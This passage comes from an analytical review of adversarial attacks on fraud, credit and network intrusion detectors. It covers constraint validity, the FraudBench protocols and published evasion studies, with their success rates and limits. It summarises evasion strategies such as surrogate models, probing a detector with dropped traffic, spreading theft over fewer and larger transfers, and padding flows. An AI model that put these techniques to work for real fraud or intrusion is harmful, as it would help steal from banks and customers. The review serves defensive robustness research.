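The distribution rules mostly exclude traffic that is unusual rather than impossible. Such traffic can still do harm, so an evaluator who enforces the rules may discard attacks that would work.

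Researchers also disagree about which features an attacker controls. Alhussien and colleagues treat the number of bytes sent by the destination as changeable. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, holds fixed the control flags and everything the victim's server sends back, which leaves 42 of 82 features changeable. Zaro's choice suits an outsider who attacks a company's server, while the broader list better suits an intruder who controls both ends of the connection.

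After each attack, Zaro repairs the altered records by rounding counts to whole numbers, keeping values within the range of the training data and putting each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. These repairs remove many absurd records, but a record can go through them and still be impossible. For example, a record could describe three packets with a smallest size of 100 bytes, a mean of 200 and a largest size of 600. The values are in the right order, but three packets with a mean of 200 bytes must total 600 bytes, and the smallest and largest alone total 700.

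Standard attacks can produce many examples that break such rules. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of network connections. They then ran seven attacks, all first developed for images, on the dataset's malicious records. Up to 80.3% of the resulting adversarial examples were invalid.

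That is the rate for the worst of the seven attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, had the lowest share of invalid examples. Grini and colleagues judged the fast gradient sign method and two multi-step versions of it less suitable for network data because these tend to alter every feature. They considered JSMA, which alters only a few chosen features, the most practical. When they attacked a convolutional network instead, four of the methods produced no valid examples.

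The validity check was fairly lenient. It rounded on-off features to 0 or 1, required exactly one protocol per record, and checked that the service and connection flag suited that protocol. It did not compare byte counts with durations or test whether the altered connection still carried out its attack, so some records that passed may also be impossible or useless.

Grini and colleagues also tried the examples on other models. Removing the invalid examples reduced the measured severity of one multi-step attack against a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, from 53.8% to 1.7%. But it increased the severity of JSMA against a classifier that compares each record with its nearest neighbours, from 35.4% to 44.1%. Severity can rise because it is now calculated over only the remaining examples, which may be unusually effective.

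The problem is well known, but some studies still test attacks without constraints. Alatwi and Morisset (2023), in *Realism versus Performance for Adversarial Examples Against DL-based NIDS*, compared ten attacks on two network datasets and concluded that some performed well but were unrealistic. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks to cybersecurity classifiers without enforcing any rules of this kind, and acknowledges that some of the altered records might not match any real flow. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also alters network features without protocol rules, but reasonably presents the results as a weakness of the model and does not claim that each example is possible traffic.

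### A loan that has to add up

An impossible record can be very close to a possible one. The monthly instalment on a standard loan follows from the amount borrowed *P*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = P × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of about 332. Suppose an attacker finds that the model labels the loan safe when the instalment is 300. If the attacker changes only the instalment, the record is inconsistent, and simple software that recalculates the figure would reject it. If the attacker also lowers the amount to about 9,032, the record is consistent again.

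A monthly interest rate of about 0.42% would also satisfy the formula, but the lender sets the rate. So would a term of about 41 months, but Lending Club, the company behind a public set of loan data, offered only 36- and 60-month terms. Of the three changes, only the smaller loan is one a borrower could simply apply for. It might not fool the model, though, because the loan amount is itself a feature and changing it to satisfy the formula could also change the model's output, so the model has to be run on the new record to find out.

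An evaluator who checks validity only after the attack finishes will discard the record with the impossible instalment and never try the one with the smaller loan.

### Enforcing the rules during the attack

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how much this matters. They attacked the same neural networks under four protocols, using the same data and the same budget of ten steps and 0.1 per feature.

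In the unconstrained protocol, the attack ignores the rules. The filtered protocol takes the same altered records and removes the invalid ones at the end. In the constrained protocol, software repairs each record after every step, and the attack continues from the repaired version. For a Lending Club loan, the software recalculates the instalment from the formula. For the IEEE-CIS payments and the simulated card payments in Sparkov, it restores each category to a single active column, so that a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The masked protocol adds the mutability mask, which stops the attack from changing features outside the attacker's control.

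Zeng and colleagues count valid flips, altered records that obey all the rules and receive a different prediction from the original. The table gives averages over three runs. The numbers of test records are estimates based on dataset size. The benchmark uses a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that, so the 1,340,968 Lending Club loans yield about 26,800 test records.

| Dataset | Test records (estimated) | Unconstrained | Filtered | Constrained | Constrained and masked |
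|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 26,800 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 11,800 | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

If the attack covered every test record, filtering the unconstrained attack's output left valid flips on about 0.01% of the loans, while constraints and masking together produced them on about 10.6% against the same model. The filtered result was low because the unconstrained attack hardly ever produced a consistent loan.

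Adding the mask restricted the attacker further, but the number of valid flips rose from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. Under the constrained protocol, 73.2% of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. The mask therefore left the total almost unchanged and made all of the flips valid, probably by keeping the attack away from fields that the repair step did not fix. For example, a borrower's number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts, and the mask protects credit-bureau records.

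On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. Repairing the categories raised the number of valid flips from 0 to 93.7 (about 0.8% of the test records), but the mask cut it to 4.3 (about 0.04%). A test has to check separately whether a record is valid and whether an attacker could produce it.

In the IEEE-CIS test, the attack's small budget lets it lower a category's active column from 1 only to 0.9 and raise another from 0 only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. The test therefore doesn't cover fraudsters who switch to another type of card, which is one of the simplest changes a thief with several cards could make.

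A fourth dataset, of card payments, served as a control. Its features are anonymised, so Zeng and colleagues had no rules to check, and filtering changed nothing.

Filtering can also make the PR-AUC misleading. On the Lending Club data, it was 0.308 without an attack, 0.105 under the unconstrained attack and 0.306 after filtering. With constraints and masking it was 0.105 again, so attacks that met the constraints damaged the ranking as much as the unconstrained attack did.

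On IEEE-CIS, the filtered score of 0.433 equals the score without an attack, although no altered record passed the filter. The software seems to have scored the original records instead, since removing every invalid record would have left nothing to score. If so, the filtered score measures ordinary performance rather than robustness. In a separate black-box test, the choice of protocol changed which kind of model ranked as most robust.

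### Flips, fraud and money

The count of valid flips includes any changed prediction, so not every valid flip is a successful fraud. A good loan that the model newly labels risky counts as much as a bad loan that it newly labels safe, but the first is a false alarm that doesn't help a dishonest borrower.

The class sizes give an upper limit on the number of useful flips. About 20% of the Lending Club loans ended in default, or roughly 5,360 of the test records. If all 2,832.3 flips had turned a predicted default into a predicted repayment, the attack would have hidden about 53% of the defaults. IEEE-CIS has about 410 frauds among its test records, so the constrained attack hid at most 23% of them and the masked attack at most 1%. The loan data also record defaults rather than fraud, and most people who default have probably not tried to deceive anyone.

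The perturbation budget does not measure what a change costs the attacker in money, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Assume that loan amounts have a standard deviation of 10,000 and applicants' incomes have one of 60,000. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations then lets a borrower ask for 1,000 less or overstate their income by 6,000, and the two changes are the same size in feature space. But asking for less means giving up 1,000 that the borrower wanted, while overstating income costs nothing unless the lender checks.

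Budgets for network traffic are just as hard to interpret. In Zaro's experiment, a budget of 0.2 lets an attack multiply a typical changeable feature by about 1.9. Nearly doubling a connection's duration could be trivial for an intruder sending a short command but a serious delay for one copying a large database.

### Two opposite errors

Counting impossible attacks overstates the risk to a detector, but discarding them afterwards can understate it. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran into both errors in a case study of AURORA. This tool scores a model's robustness from 0 to 100, giving less weight to altered records that are invalid or very far from the originals. The case study evaluated an intrusion detector built from decision trees, using 1,000 network flows and only four underlying features.

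An unconstrained attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that record the state of a connection and should contain only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues rounded the values and restored the categories after the attack, the rate fell to 42.9%, so the unconstrained result alone would have made the attack look almost twice as successful.

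AURORA's weighting reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%, which was right for those records but made the detector look safe. The detector's average score was 83, or "very robust", against the unsuitable attacks and 65 against attacks adapted to this kind of data. The scores for the most effective attacks were further apart, at 73 and 13. The 13 came from A2PM, which follows limits set for each feature and made the detector label 84.5% of 737 malicious flows as harmless.

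Neither of the last two scores is quite right. AURORA combines three measures but discounts only two of them, so the 73 still includes a large loss of accuracy on impossible records. The 13 may be too low, because A2PM could change a flow's protocol and connection state, which Alhussien and colleagues treat as fixed. An intruder whose attack works over only one protocol couldn't use an example that switches to another.

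## How well do attacks on fraud detectors work?

Reported success rates for attacks on fraud detectors range from 0% to 100%, depending on what the attacker knew, which model was the target and what the researchers counted as success. There are few experiments to draw on. Banks rarely release data or test results, and Lunghi and colleagues found only a few attacks on fraud detectors when they reviewed the field in 2023.

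### Early attacks on loans, purchase histories and transfers

Ready-made attacks from image research failed completely at first. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) ran three of them against a decision-tree model that screened German loan applications, with risky applications standing in for frauds. The model had correctly flagged 82 risky applications, and the attacks got none of them through. The attacks stopped altering an application once its score fell below 0.5, but the model rejected everything above 0.192. The attack software therefore counted an application with a score of 0.4 as a success, although the model still rejected it.

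When Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks the true threshold, all 82 applications passed. They still passed when the attacks could use only realistic values and had to leave four fields, including age, unchanged. One application passed after a change to just the applicant's checking account status, which lowered its score from 0.275 to 0.127. However, a lender could often check that status, and an applicant who is a poor risk has not necessarily lied.

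Cartella and colleagues also ran the only test described here that used a live fraud detection system, which they do not identify. They used a surrogate model to prepare 44 altered frauds, then submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the originals, but it accepted only six (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%.

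Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, studied deep networks that read a customer's purchases in order. In their most realistic attacks, the attacker cannot alter past purchases but can add new ones at the end, as a card thief could. The attacker chooses these purchases using a surrogate model trained on a separate part of the data. Adding six purchases to histories that averaged 268 transactions changed 56% of one network's predictions about who would default on a loan. In a test on another dataset, the price of the extra purchase made little difference, because the network relied mainly on the type of shop.

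None of the four tasks was fraud detection. Two networks estimated customers' age groups, and one predicted which customers would leave the bank. The rates include changes in either direction, so relabelling a reliable borrower as a likely defaulter counts as a success. The attack worked best when the surrogate resembled the target. On one of the age datasets, adding four purchases changed 81% of predictions when the surrogate and target were the same kind of network, but only 20% when they were different kinds.

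### Thieves who can see the victim's account

In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) tested BankSealer, a system that ranks online bank transfers by risk of fraud, against a thief who imitates the customer's habits. Using data from a large Italian bank, they confirmed that such attacks were feasible. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) then tested six detectors, including BankSealer with the settings a bank's own analysts chose.

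The thief in the 2020 study has infected the victim's device or stolen their login details, and can see a month of the victim's past transactions, 18 on average. The thief trains a surrogate detector on an old set of transactions from the same bank. Before each transfer, the thief chooses an amount and a time, and goes ahead only if the surrogate labels the transfer legitimate.

The table shows the results when the thief knew nothing about the real detector and tried to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts, €4 million in all. The bank could inspect 1% of transactions.

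| Detector | Recall on ordinary frauds | Evasion rate | Attacks detected | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% | €0.65 million |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 93.6% | 80% | 69% | €1.27 million |
| Hybrid with analysts' feedback | 89.7% | 54% | 100% | €0.34 million |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% | €1.59 million |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% | €2.33 million |
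| BankSealer | 11.5% | 95% | 6% | €2.14 million |

BankSealer missed 95% of the disguised frauds, but it already missed 88.5% of the ordinary ones, so the attack added little. The neural network is a better example of brittleness because it missed about 13% of ordinary frauds but 85% of disguised ones.

The evasion rate is an average over victims, so an account with one attempted transfer counts as much as an account with 20. The money stolen from the bank with the random forest amounts to about 260 successful transfers out of roughly 936 attempts, or 28%, which is less than half the 63% evasion rate in the table. The same calculation gives about 68% for the neural network.

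A bank that reacts quickly would probably lose even less. The random forest flagged at least one transfer in 93% of the attacks, but Carminati and colleagues counted every transfer it missed, including those a bank could have prevented by freezing the account after the first alert.

Making fewer, larger transfers gave the detectors fewer chances to catch the thief. With five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts, the random forest detected 68% of attacks instead of 93%, and losses rose to €8.1 million. Losses rose partly because the thief was trying to steal more, €24 million in total, but they also rose as a share of the planned amount, from 16% to 34%.

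Partial knowledge of the detector helped little. When the thief also knew how the bank computed its features, their evasion rate against the random forest rose from 63% to 65% in the test with small transfers and from 62% to 65% in the test with the largest transfers, but fell from 60% to 52% in a test with ten transfers of €10,000. A thief with a perfect copy of the detector evaded it 100% of the time, but only because they could cancel every transfer that the copy flagged. In the test with the largest transfers, this thief took €7.7 million from the bank that used the random forest, slightly less than the uninformed thief took.

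Carminati and colleagues used real customer transactions, but they removed all known frauds and added artificial ones designed with banking experts. The detectors may have learned these artificial patterns more easily than those of actual thieves.

### Learning from accepted and blocked payments

Most card thieves have neither a bank's old data nor access to the victim's account. FRAUD-RLA, by Lunghi and colleagues, models an attacker who has nothing but stolen cards. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a reward. Each action is a choice of payment details, and the reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it. Each attempt uses a card with a different history, which the program never sees.

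Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments, the public set of real card payments from 2013, and artificial data unrelated to payments. They attacked a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values, and compared the results with a simpler attack that copied the statistical pattern of genuine payments. In the simulated data, the attacker could not see the card's history or the shop's. In the real data, the attacker could not see half the features and could see but not change another quarter. The table gives the average success rate over all attempts, starting from the first.

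| Data and detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated payments, the two detectors caught ordinary fraud about equally well, with recalls of 82% for the random forest and 81% for the neural network. The attack barely raised the random forest's miss rate above its usual 18%, but the neural network failed quickly and almost completely. On average, 80% of the attacker's first 300 payments got past the network, and 93% of the first 1,000 did, which implies that about 99% of attempts 301 to 1,000 succeeded. The attacker knew nothing about any card, so it must have found one general kind of payment that the network accepted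 on nearly every card.

The gap was even wider on the easiest artificial dataset. When the attacker could not control three quarters of the features, the attack succeeded in 96% of attempts against the neural network and 3% against the random forest.

If the bank blocked a card after each failed attempt, a thief with 50 cards could not learn this way, because about 60 of the first 300 attempts failed even against the neural network on simulated payments. Lunghi and colleagues report no averages for fewer than 300 attempts, so it is unclear how much a thief would learn from the first 50 or 60 attempts.

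The attacker's task is easier in this experiment than it would be at a bank, because the attacker sees the detector's decision immediately, the detector never changes, and there is no limit on how often payments can be made. Lunghi and colleagues also left out categorical features such as card type, and they say the attack would need to be adapted before it could threaten a real system.

Their use of equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments probably has the opposite effect. The neural network's precision was 95% on the balanced simulated data, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4%. If only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, as in the real card data, the network would produce about 30 false alerts for each correct one. A bank would have to raise the alert threshold to reduce the false alerts, which would let more disguised frauds through.

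### Attacks that carry over to another model

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker complete knowledge of one fraud detector, then tested the altered frauds on a second. They trained both detectors on the 2013 card payments. The first was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The fast gradient sign method reduced its recall from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that now went undetected, 34 also got past the second detector, a random forest, which gives the paper's headline transfer rate of 94%.

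Neither model was a deep network, and the changes were large. The attack moved every feature by 2.2, whatever its scale. In the one example Fok and colleagues print, this took one feature from −0.15 to −2.35 and another from about zero to −2.2, while the payment fell from €19.73 to €17.53. Most of the features are statistical mixtures of the original columns, so outsiders can't tell what payment, if any, would produce the new values. Fok and colleagues report no test with random changes of the same size, so the random forest may simply have handled such unusual records badly.

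Recall stopped falling when the changes grew beyond 2.2. Fok and colleagues suggest that the records may have moved too far from the original data. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a linear model, whose score keeps falling as the changes grow. A numerical fault is more likely. When the model is almost certain that a payment is fraudulent, the computed gradient can round to zero, and the attack then changes nothing. If that happened here, a better attack would have reduced recall below 56%.

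Carminati and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They altered the aggregated features of bank transfers directly, which only someone inside the bank could do. Two of their three attacks fooled a neural network about 99% and 98% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records fooled a random forest trained on the same data with the same features. How well attacks transfer between fraud detectors therefore varies with the data, the attack and the size of the changes.

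### Gangs that surround their frauds with harmless neighbours

Some detectors also consider how events are connected. A graph neural network treats each review, account or claim as a node and links related nodes, such as reviews by the same person. It then scores each node partly by its neighbours. This helps expose groups of fraudsters, but a gang can create new nodes and link them to its frauds to make the frauds look innocent.

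Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested such an attack with MonTi, a program that designs all of a gang's new nodes and links together. Their data covered fake news, spam reviews and insurance claims, the last from an unnamed insurer. The attacker sees the whole original graph and some of the correct labels, but not the detector, and plans the attack on a simpler surrogate model. The table shows the share of the gangs' frauds that three specialised detectors missed before and after the attack.

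| Detector | Fake news | Spam reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The attack was weakest on the insurance dataset, the only financial one of the three, even though the gangs there could add proportionally more nodes. It raised the share of missed claims by 2 to 4 percentage points for two detectors and by about 12 for the third. None of the datasets contains payments, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a bank's network of accounts and devices.

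The attack worked better for larger gangs. In the fake-news data, it raised the share of frauds that CARE-GNN missed from 55.0% to 98.7% for gangs with more than 1,000 nodes, counting their immediate neighbors. For gangs with at most ten, the share rose only from 48.0% to 58.7%. Part of this difference arose because Choi and colleagues let larger gangs add more nodes.

The attacker also sees more of the graph than a real one probably would. A gang knows its own members and can look up public reviews, but it is unlikely to have an insurer's full record of who is connected to whom. The new nodes are also only lists of feature values. In the fake-news data, each node has 768 values, which MonTi keeps within the range found in real articles, but nobody wrote an article that would produce them.

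### How spending history hinders and helps a thief

Features such as spending over the past day depend on earlier payments that a card thief usually can't see. The experiments give conflicting results on how much protection this gives.

In the simulated payments of FRAUD-RLA, the attack succeeded against the random forest in 75% of 4,000 attempts when the attacker could set every feature. Hiding only the customer's history from the attacker reduced success to 74%, hiding only the shop's history reduced it to 53%, and hiding both reduced it to 28%. The same restrictions did not protect the neural network, where success stayed between 89% and 97%. Hiding features protects a detector only if the detector relies on them enough to reject a payment whose other details look safe.

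A thief's first successful fraud can also make the next one harder to detect, because it becomes part of the card's payment history. Suppose a card has ten past payments averaging €40, and the detector compares each new amount with that average. A first fraud of €400 is ten times the average. If the bank accepts it, the average rises to €72.73, and a second payment of €400 is only 5.5 times the average. However, the second payment also raises the total for the past day from €400 to €800, which looks more suspicious. Whether the first fraud helps the thief therefore depends on whether the model gives more weight to long-term averages or short-term totals.

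A thief who can read the history can also use a surrogate to check how a transfer would look at different times before sending it. The transfer's feature values change over time because old transactions drop out of the totals. Carminati and colleagues built their attack on this, but for many transfers no version looked safe. Even with a perfect copy of the random forest, their thief could go ahead with only 31% to 39% of the planned transfers.

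### What anonymised public data cannot show

FRAUD-RLA and *Foe for Fraud* both use the 2013 card data, which are very common in fraud detection research. The data cover two days and contain 492 frauds. Besides the time and amount of each payment, they include 28 features that are mixtures of the bank's original columns, so researchers can't tell which ones a thief could change. FRAUD-RLA assigns these features at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups, while *Foe for Fraud* changes all of them.

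The losses are just as hard to estimate. Recall gives the €19.73 payment in *Foe for Fraud* the same weight as one of €2,000. Researchers could add up the amounts of the missed frauds instead, but the data don't record how much the bank recovered, or whether the bank, the shop or the customer bore the loss.

A cardholder may notice a fraud weeks later and ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Until then, the bank may have recorded the payment as genuine. The dataset's two days of payments already have their final labels, so they can't reproduce this delay. They also have no card identifiers, so an experimenter can't block a card after an alert and see what happens to the thief's later payments.

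The data also don't show what a human reviewer would have done. Cartella and colleagues had no actual reviewer look at the results, and instead assumed that staff check ten of the twenty fields in a loan application. When they steered one attack away from those fields, the number of changes to them fell from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. None of these experiments models scams in which a thief persuades the real customer to make the payment.

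### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, defines the transfer rate as the proportion of examples fooling one model that also fool a second. By this definition, the rate in *Foe for Fraud* is 94%. The same 34 successes are about 38% of the roughly 90 frauds that the logistic regression had caught before the attack. The other studies divide by different totals.

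| Study and target | What the attacker has | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartella and colleagues, live system | A surrogate | 13.6% | Altered frauds submitted |
| Fursov and colleagues, loan defaults | Data on other customers | 56% | All predictions, in either direction |
| Carminati and colleagues, neural network | The victim's history and an old dataset | 85% | Transfers the surrogate had approved, averaged by victim |
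| Lunghi and colleagues, neural network on simulated payments | Accepted or blocked payments | 97% | The first 4,000 attempts |
| Fok and colleagues, random forest | Full access to another model | 94% | Frauds that had already fooled that model |
| Choi and colleagues, CARE-GNN on insurance | The whole graph and some labels | 18.6% | All gang frauds, including the 16.4% missed before the attack |

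The experiments behind the 97% and 13.6% figures differ in almost every respect, so the gap between the figures does not measure how much safer live systems are than laboratory models. The live system may have been harder to fool, or the surrogate may have been a poor copy of it. Lunghi and colleagues also let their attacker learn from thousands of responses, while Cartella and colleagues made 44 submissions.

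Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the data and the attacker stay the same. They show that an attacker can get many frauds past some detectors without access to their internals, and that recall on ordinary fraud poorly predicts which detectors are vulnerable. In FRAUD-RLA, one detector accepted 28% of the attacker's payments and another accepted 97%, although their recall differed by one percentage point.

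## How well do attacks on network intrusion detectors work?

Two recent evasion methods got more than 90% of malicious flows past the intrusion detectors in their tests. Only one sent actual packets, and its tests measured the effect of just two of the twelve attacks it disguised. There is therefore much better evidence that an intruder can fool these models than that a disguised attack still works.

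Many early experiments only edited rows of flow statistics. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) reviewed this work in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* and found that many papers don't explain how the altered traffic stays valid. They criticized a study that injected altered packets back into the traffic for the same reason.

### From statistics to connections

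In *FENCE*, an early step towards real traffic, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a neural network for detecting botnets (groups of infected computers under an intruder's control) in traffic recorded at a Czech university. Its input was 756 features summarising a computer's connections over one minute, and the attacker could influence 432 of them.

At each step, the attack software changes the feature that would lower the malicious score most, then updates every feature that depends on it. For example, if it adds a connection, it also recalculates the total bytes and the shortest and longest durations. Once the model classifies the features as benign, the software converts the changes into a list of extra connections. The intruder leaves the existing connections alone, so the original attack continues unchanged.

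Before the attack, the neural network caught 397 of 407 malicious examples. When the attack could make large enough changes, it succeeded 99% of the time and needed at most 12 extra connections. However, the attacker knew the whole model, and Chernikova and Oprea wrote the extra connections as log records instead of sending them over a network.

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, studied an attacker who sees only whether a flow gets through. Using their framework TIKI-TAKA, first published in 2020, they ran five black-box attacks from image research on three deep networks, with 50,000 malicious flows from a public dataset. The attacks could change 22 of the 65 features, mostly timing features, each by no more than 20%. The highest success rate was 35.7%.

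Success rates varied greatly between types of attack. One kind of flood almost never evaded detection, while another evaded it about 68% of the time in most tests. With one slow denial-of-service attack, the same method got 99% of flows past the simplest neural network and none past a convolutional one. Flows from infiltration, in which an intruder works from inside the computer network, evaded detection about 56% of the time. But in a related test, similar neural networks labelled 91% to 97% of unaltered infiltration flows harmless, so some of the 56% may be flows that the detector would have missed anyway.

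The attacks averaged from 357 to about 95,000 queries for each successful flow, depending on which of the five methods was used. The features they could change also included the timing of the victim's replies, which an outside attacker controls only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues checked that related values stayed consistent, but they edited features and sent no packets.

### Learning from dropped traffic

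*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that alters the packets themselves. It assumes the detector stands between the internet and the victim and drops any flow it classifies as malicious. The attacker sends harmless traffic with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack, and learns only whether this traffic gets through.

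The attack combines a model and a program. The model, trained on more than a million ordinary flows, predicts normal packet sizes and delays at a given point in a flow. The program uses reinforcement learning to choose which packets to change or where to insert new ones, and the model supplies the sizes and delays. The program earns a reward when a flow gets past the detector, and the reward is reduced for large changes or for weakening the attack. It makes at most ten changes to each flow.

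Liu and colleagues took recordings of 12 attacks from public datasets, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and web attacks, and sent altered versions as real packets on a laboratory network. Three of the six target detectors used deep learning. The detectors missed an average of 96.65% of the malicious flows. Kitsune, which uses small neural networks to learn what normal traffic looks like, did best but still missed 91.8%. Randomly changing the timing of the same number of packets evaded detection only about 16% of the time, so the detectors were not failing on just any unusual traffic.

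The program usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes to learn. Against one detector, it reached 36% of its eventual success rate after 200 probes and 89% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues point out that a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows a second, so the probes would add little traffic. But a defender can log every flow the detector drops, and a run of dropped flows with similar patterns would be a sign of an attack.

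The method can't learn from a detector that only raises alerts. If the detector blocks the sender's address after the first bad flow, each probe uses up one of the attacker's addresses. Liu and colleagues argue that defenders avoid such blocking because many legitimate users may share one address. That assumption is reasonable for a public website but weaker for a company's internal network.

Liu and colleagues checked that the attacks kept their effect by comparing the sending rates of two floods before and after the changes, and found almost no difference. This is a sensible test for a flood, which works through volume, but they did not report whether the altered scans still found anything or the altered web attacks still worked. The software can disguise about 4,239 packets a second. Even at 1,500 bytes each, that is only about 51 megabits a second, so disguising a very large flood would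 take a lot of computing power.

### Building a flow packet by packet

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but it modifies a malicious flow one packet at a time. It can pad a packet, add control flags or change the delay before it, while keeping the original content. After each packet, software recalculates the flow's statistics and gives them to the detector. Because the statistics all come from the same list of packets, they are always consistent with one another.

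The attacker supposedly knows neither the detector's features nor its model, but the attack program's training reward depends on the probability that the detector assigns to the "harmless" label after every packet. A real intruder would rarely see these probabilities.

The tests covered six detectors, two of them deep networks, and five types of attack, including password guessing and scanning. PLAA's evasion rate, measured on the flows each detector had originally caught, averaged 92.78%. You et al. ran all the tests on stored datasets and sent no padded requests to a server, so the results don't show whether a server would have accepted them.

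The program loses reward if it changes the traffic rate, but it still changed the rate of password-guessing flows that evaded detection by an average of 40% to 76%, depending on the detector. You et al. attribute this to slowing the attack down. If guessing slowed by 76%, a search that used to take one day would take a little over four. A patient intruder could accept that delay, but it gives the defender more time to notice failed logins. Slow denial-of-service attacks rely on sending very little traffic, but padding made them faster, and their rate changed by 33% to 63%.

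### An attacker with half of the data

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) studies a black-box attack in the Internet of Things, meaning networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. The attacker builds a similar network, trains a surrogate detector on its traffic and uses the surrogate to prepare the attack, without ever querying the target.

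The software moves a malicious flow's duration, packet count and byte count towards the averages for harmless traffic. It tries changing each feature alone and in combination, and stops when the surrogate model labels the flow harmless. It keeps dependent features, such as packets per second, consistent with the new values.

The attacks targeted four simpler models, none of them deep networks. A decision-tree model caught 14% of distributed floods on one dataset, down from 100%, and 38% on another, down from 96%. Averaged over the surrogates, the four detectors caught between 49% and 64% of the altered attacks.

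Debicha and colleagues split each dataset in half and gave one half to the attacker instead of building a second network, so the surrogate was trained on data from the same devices and attacks as the target. A real attacker who copied a stranger's network from public information would probably get a less accurate surrogate.

The experiment also altered flow records rather than replaying traffic. Debicha and colleagues describe the changes in duration, at most 1.17 seconds on one dataset, as subtle, but they may not be for a short flow. A flow stretched from 0.1 to 1.1 seconds sends the same data at an eleventh of the rate. Moving a flood's packet count towards the average for harmless traffic can also mean sending fewer packets, which weakens the flood.

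The table compares the five experiments.

| Study | What the attacker learns from the detector | Main result | Real packets sent? | Was the attack shown to work? | Change in speed or volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernikova and Oprea | Everything | 99% success | No | No, but the original traffic is unchanged | Up to 12 extra connections |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a flow passes | Up to 35.7% success | No | No | Up to 20% per changed feature |
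| Liu and colleagues | Whether a flow passes | 96.65% success | Yes, in a laboratory | Sending rate only, for two floods | Almost none for those two |
| You and colleagues | Probabilities | 92.78% success | No | No | 40–76% for password guessing |
| Debicha and colleagues | Nothing | 49–64% of attacks still detected | No | No | Up to 1.17 seconds in duration on one dataset |

### Accurate models that collapsed

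Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether accuracy on ordinary traffic predicts robustness, and whether some kinds of attack are easier to disguise than others. They used about 1.23 million flows from ACI-IoT-2023, a public dataset of traffic from connected devices, and trained three models to sort them into 12 classes, one for harmless traffic and 11 for types of attack.

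Raj and colleagues altered the flows with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and a stronger method that takes 40 steps. The table gives the sizes of the changes as fractions of each feature's standard deviation. Gradients are not available for a random forest, so they attacked it with flows designed to fool the convolutional network.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | One step, size 0.01 | 40 steps, size 0.01 | 40 steps, size 0.1 |
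|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM, another neural network | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

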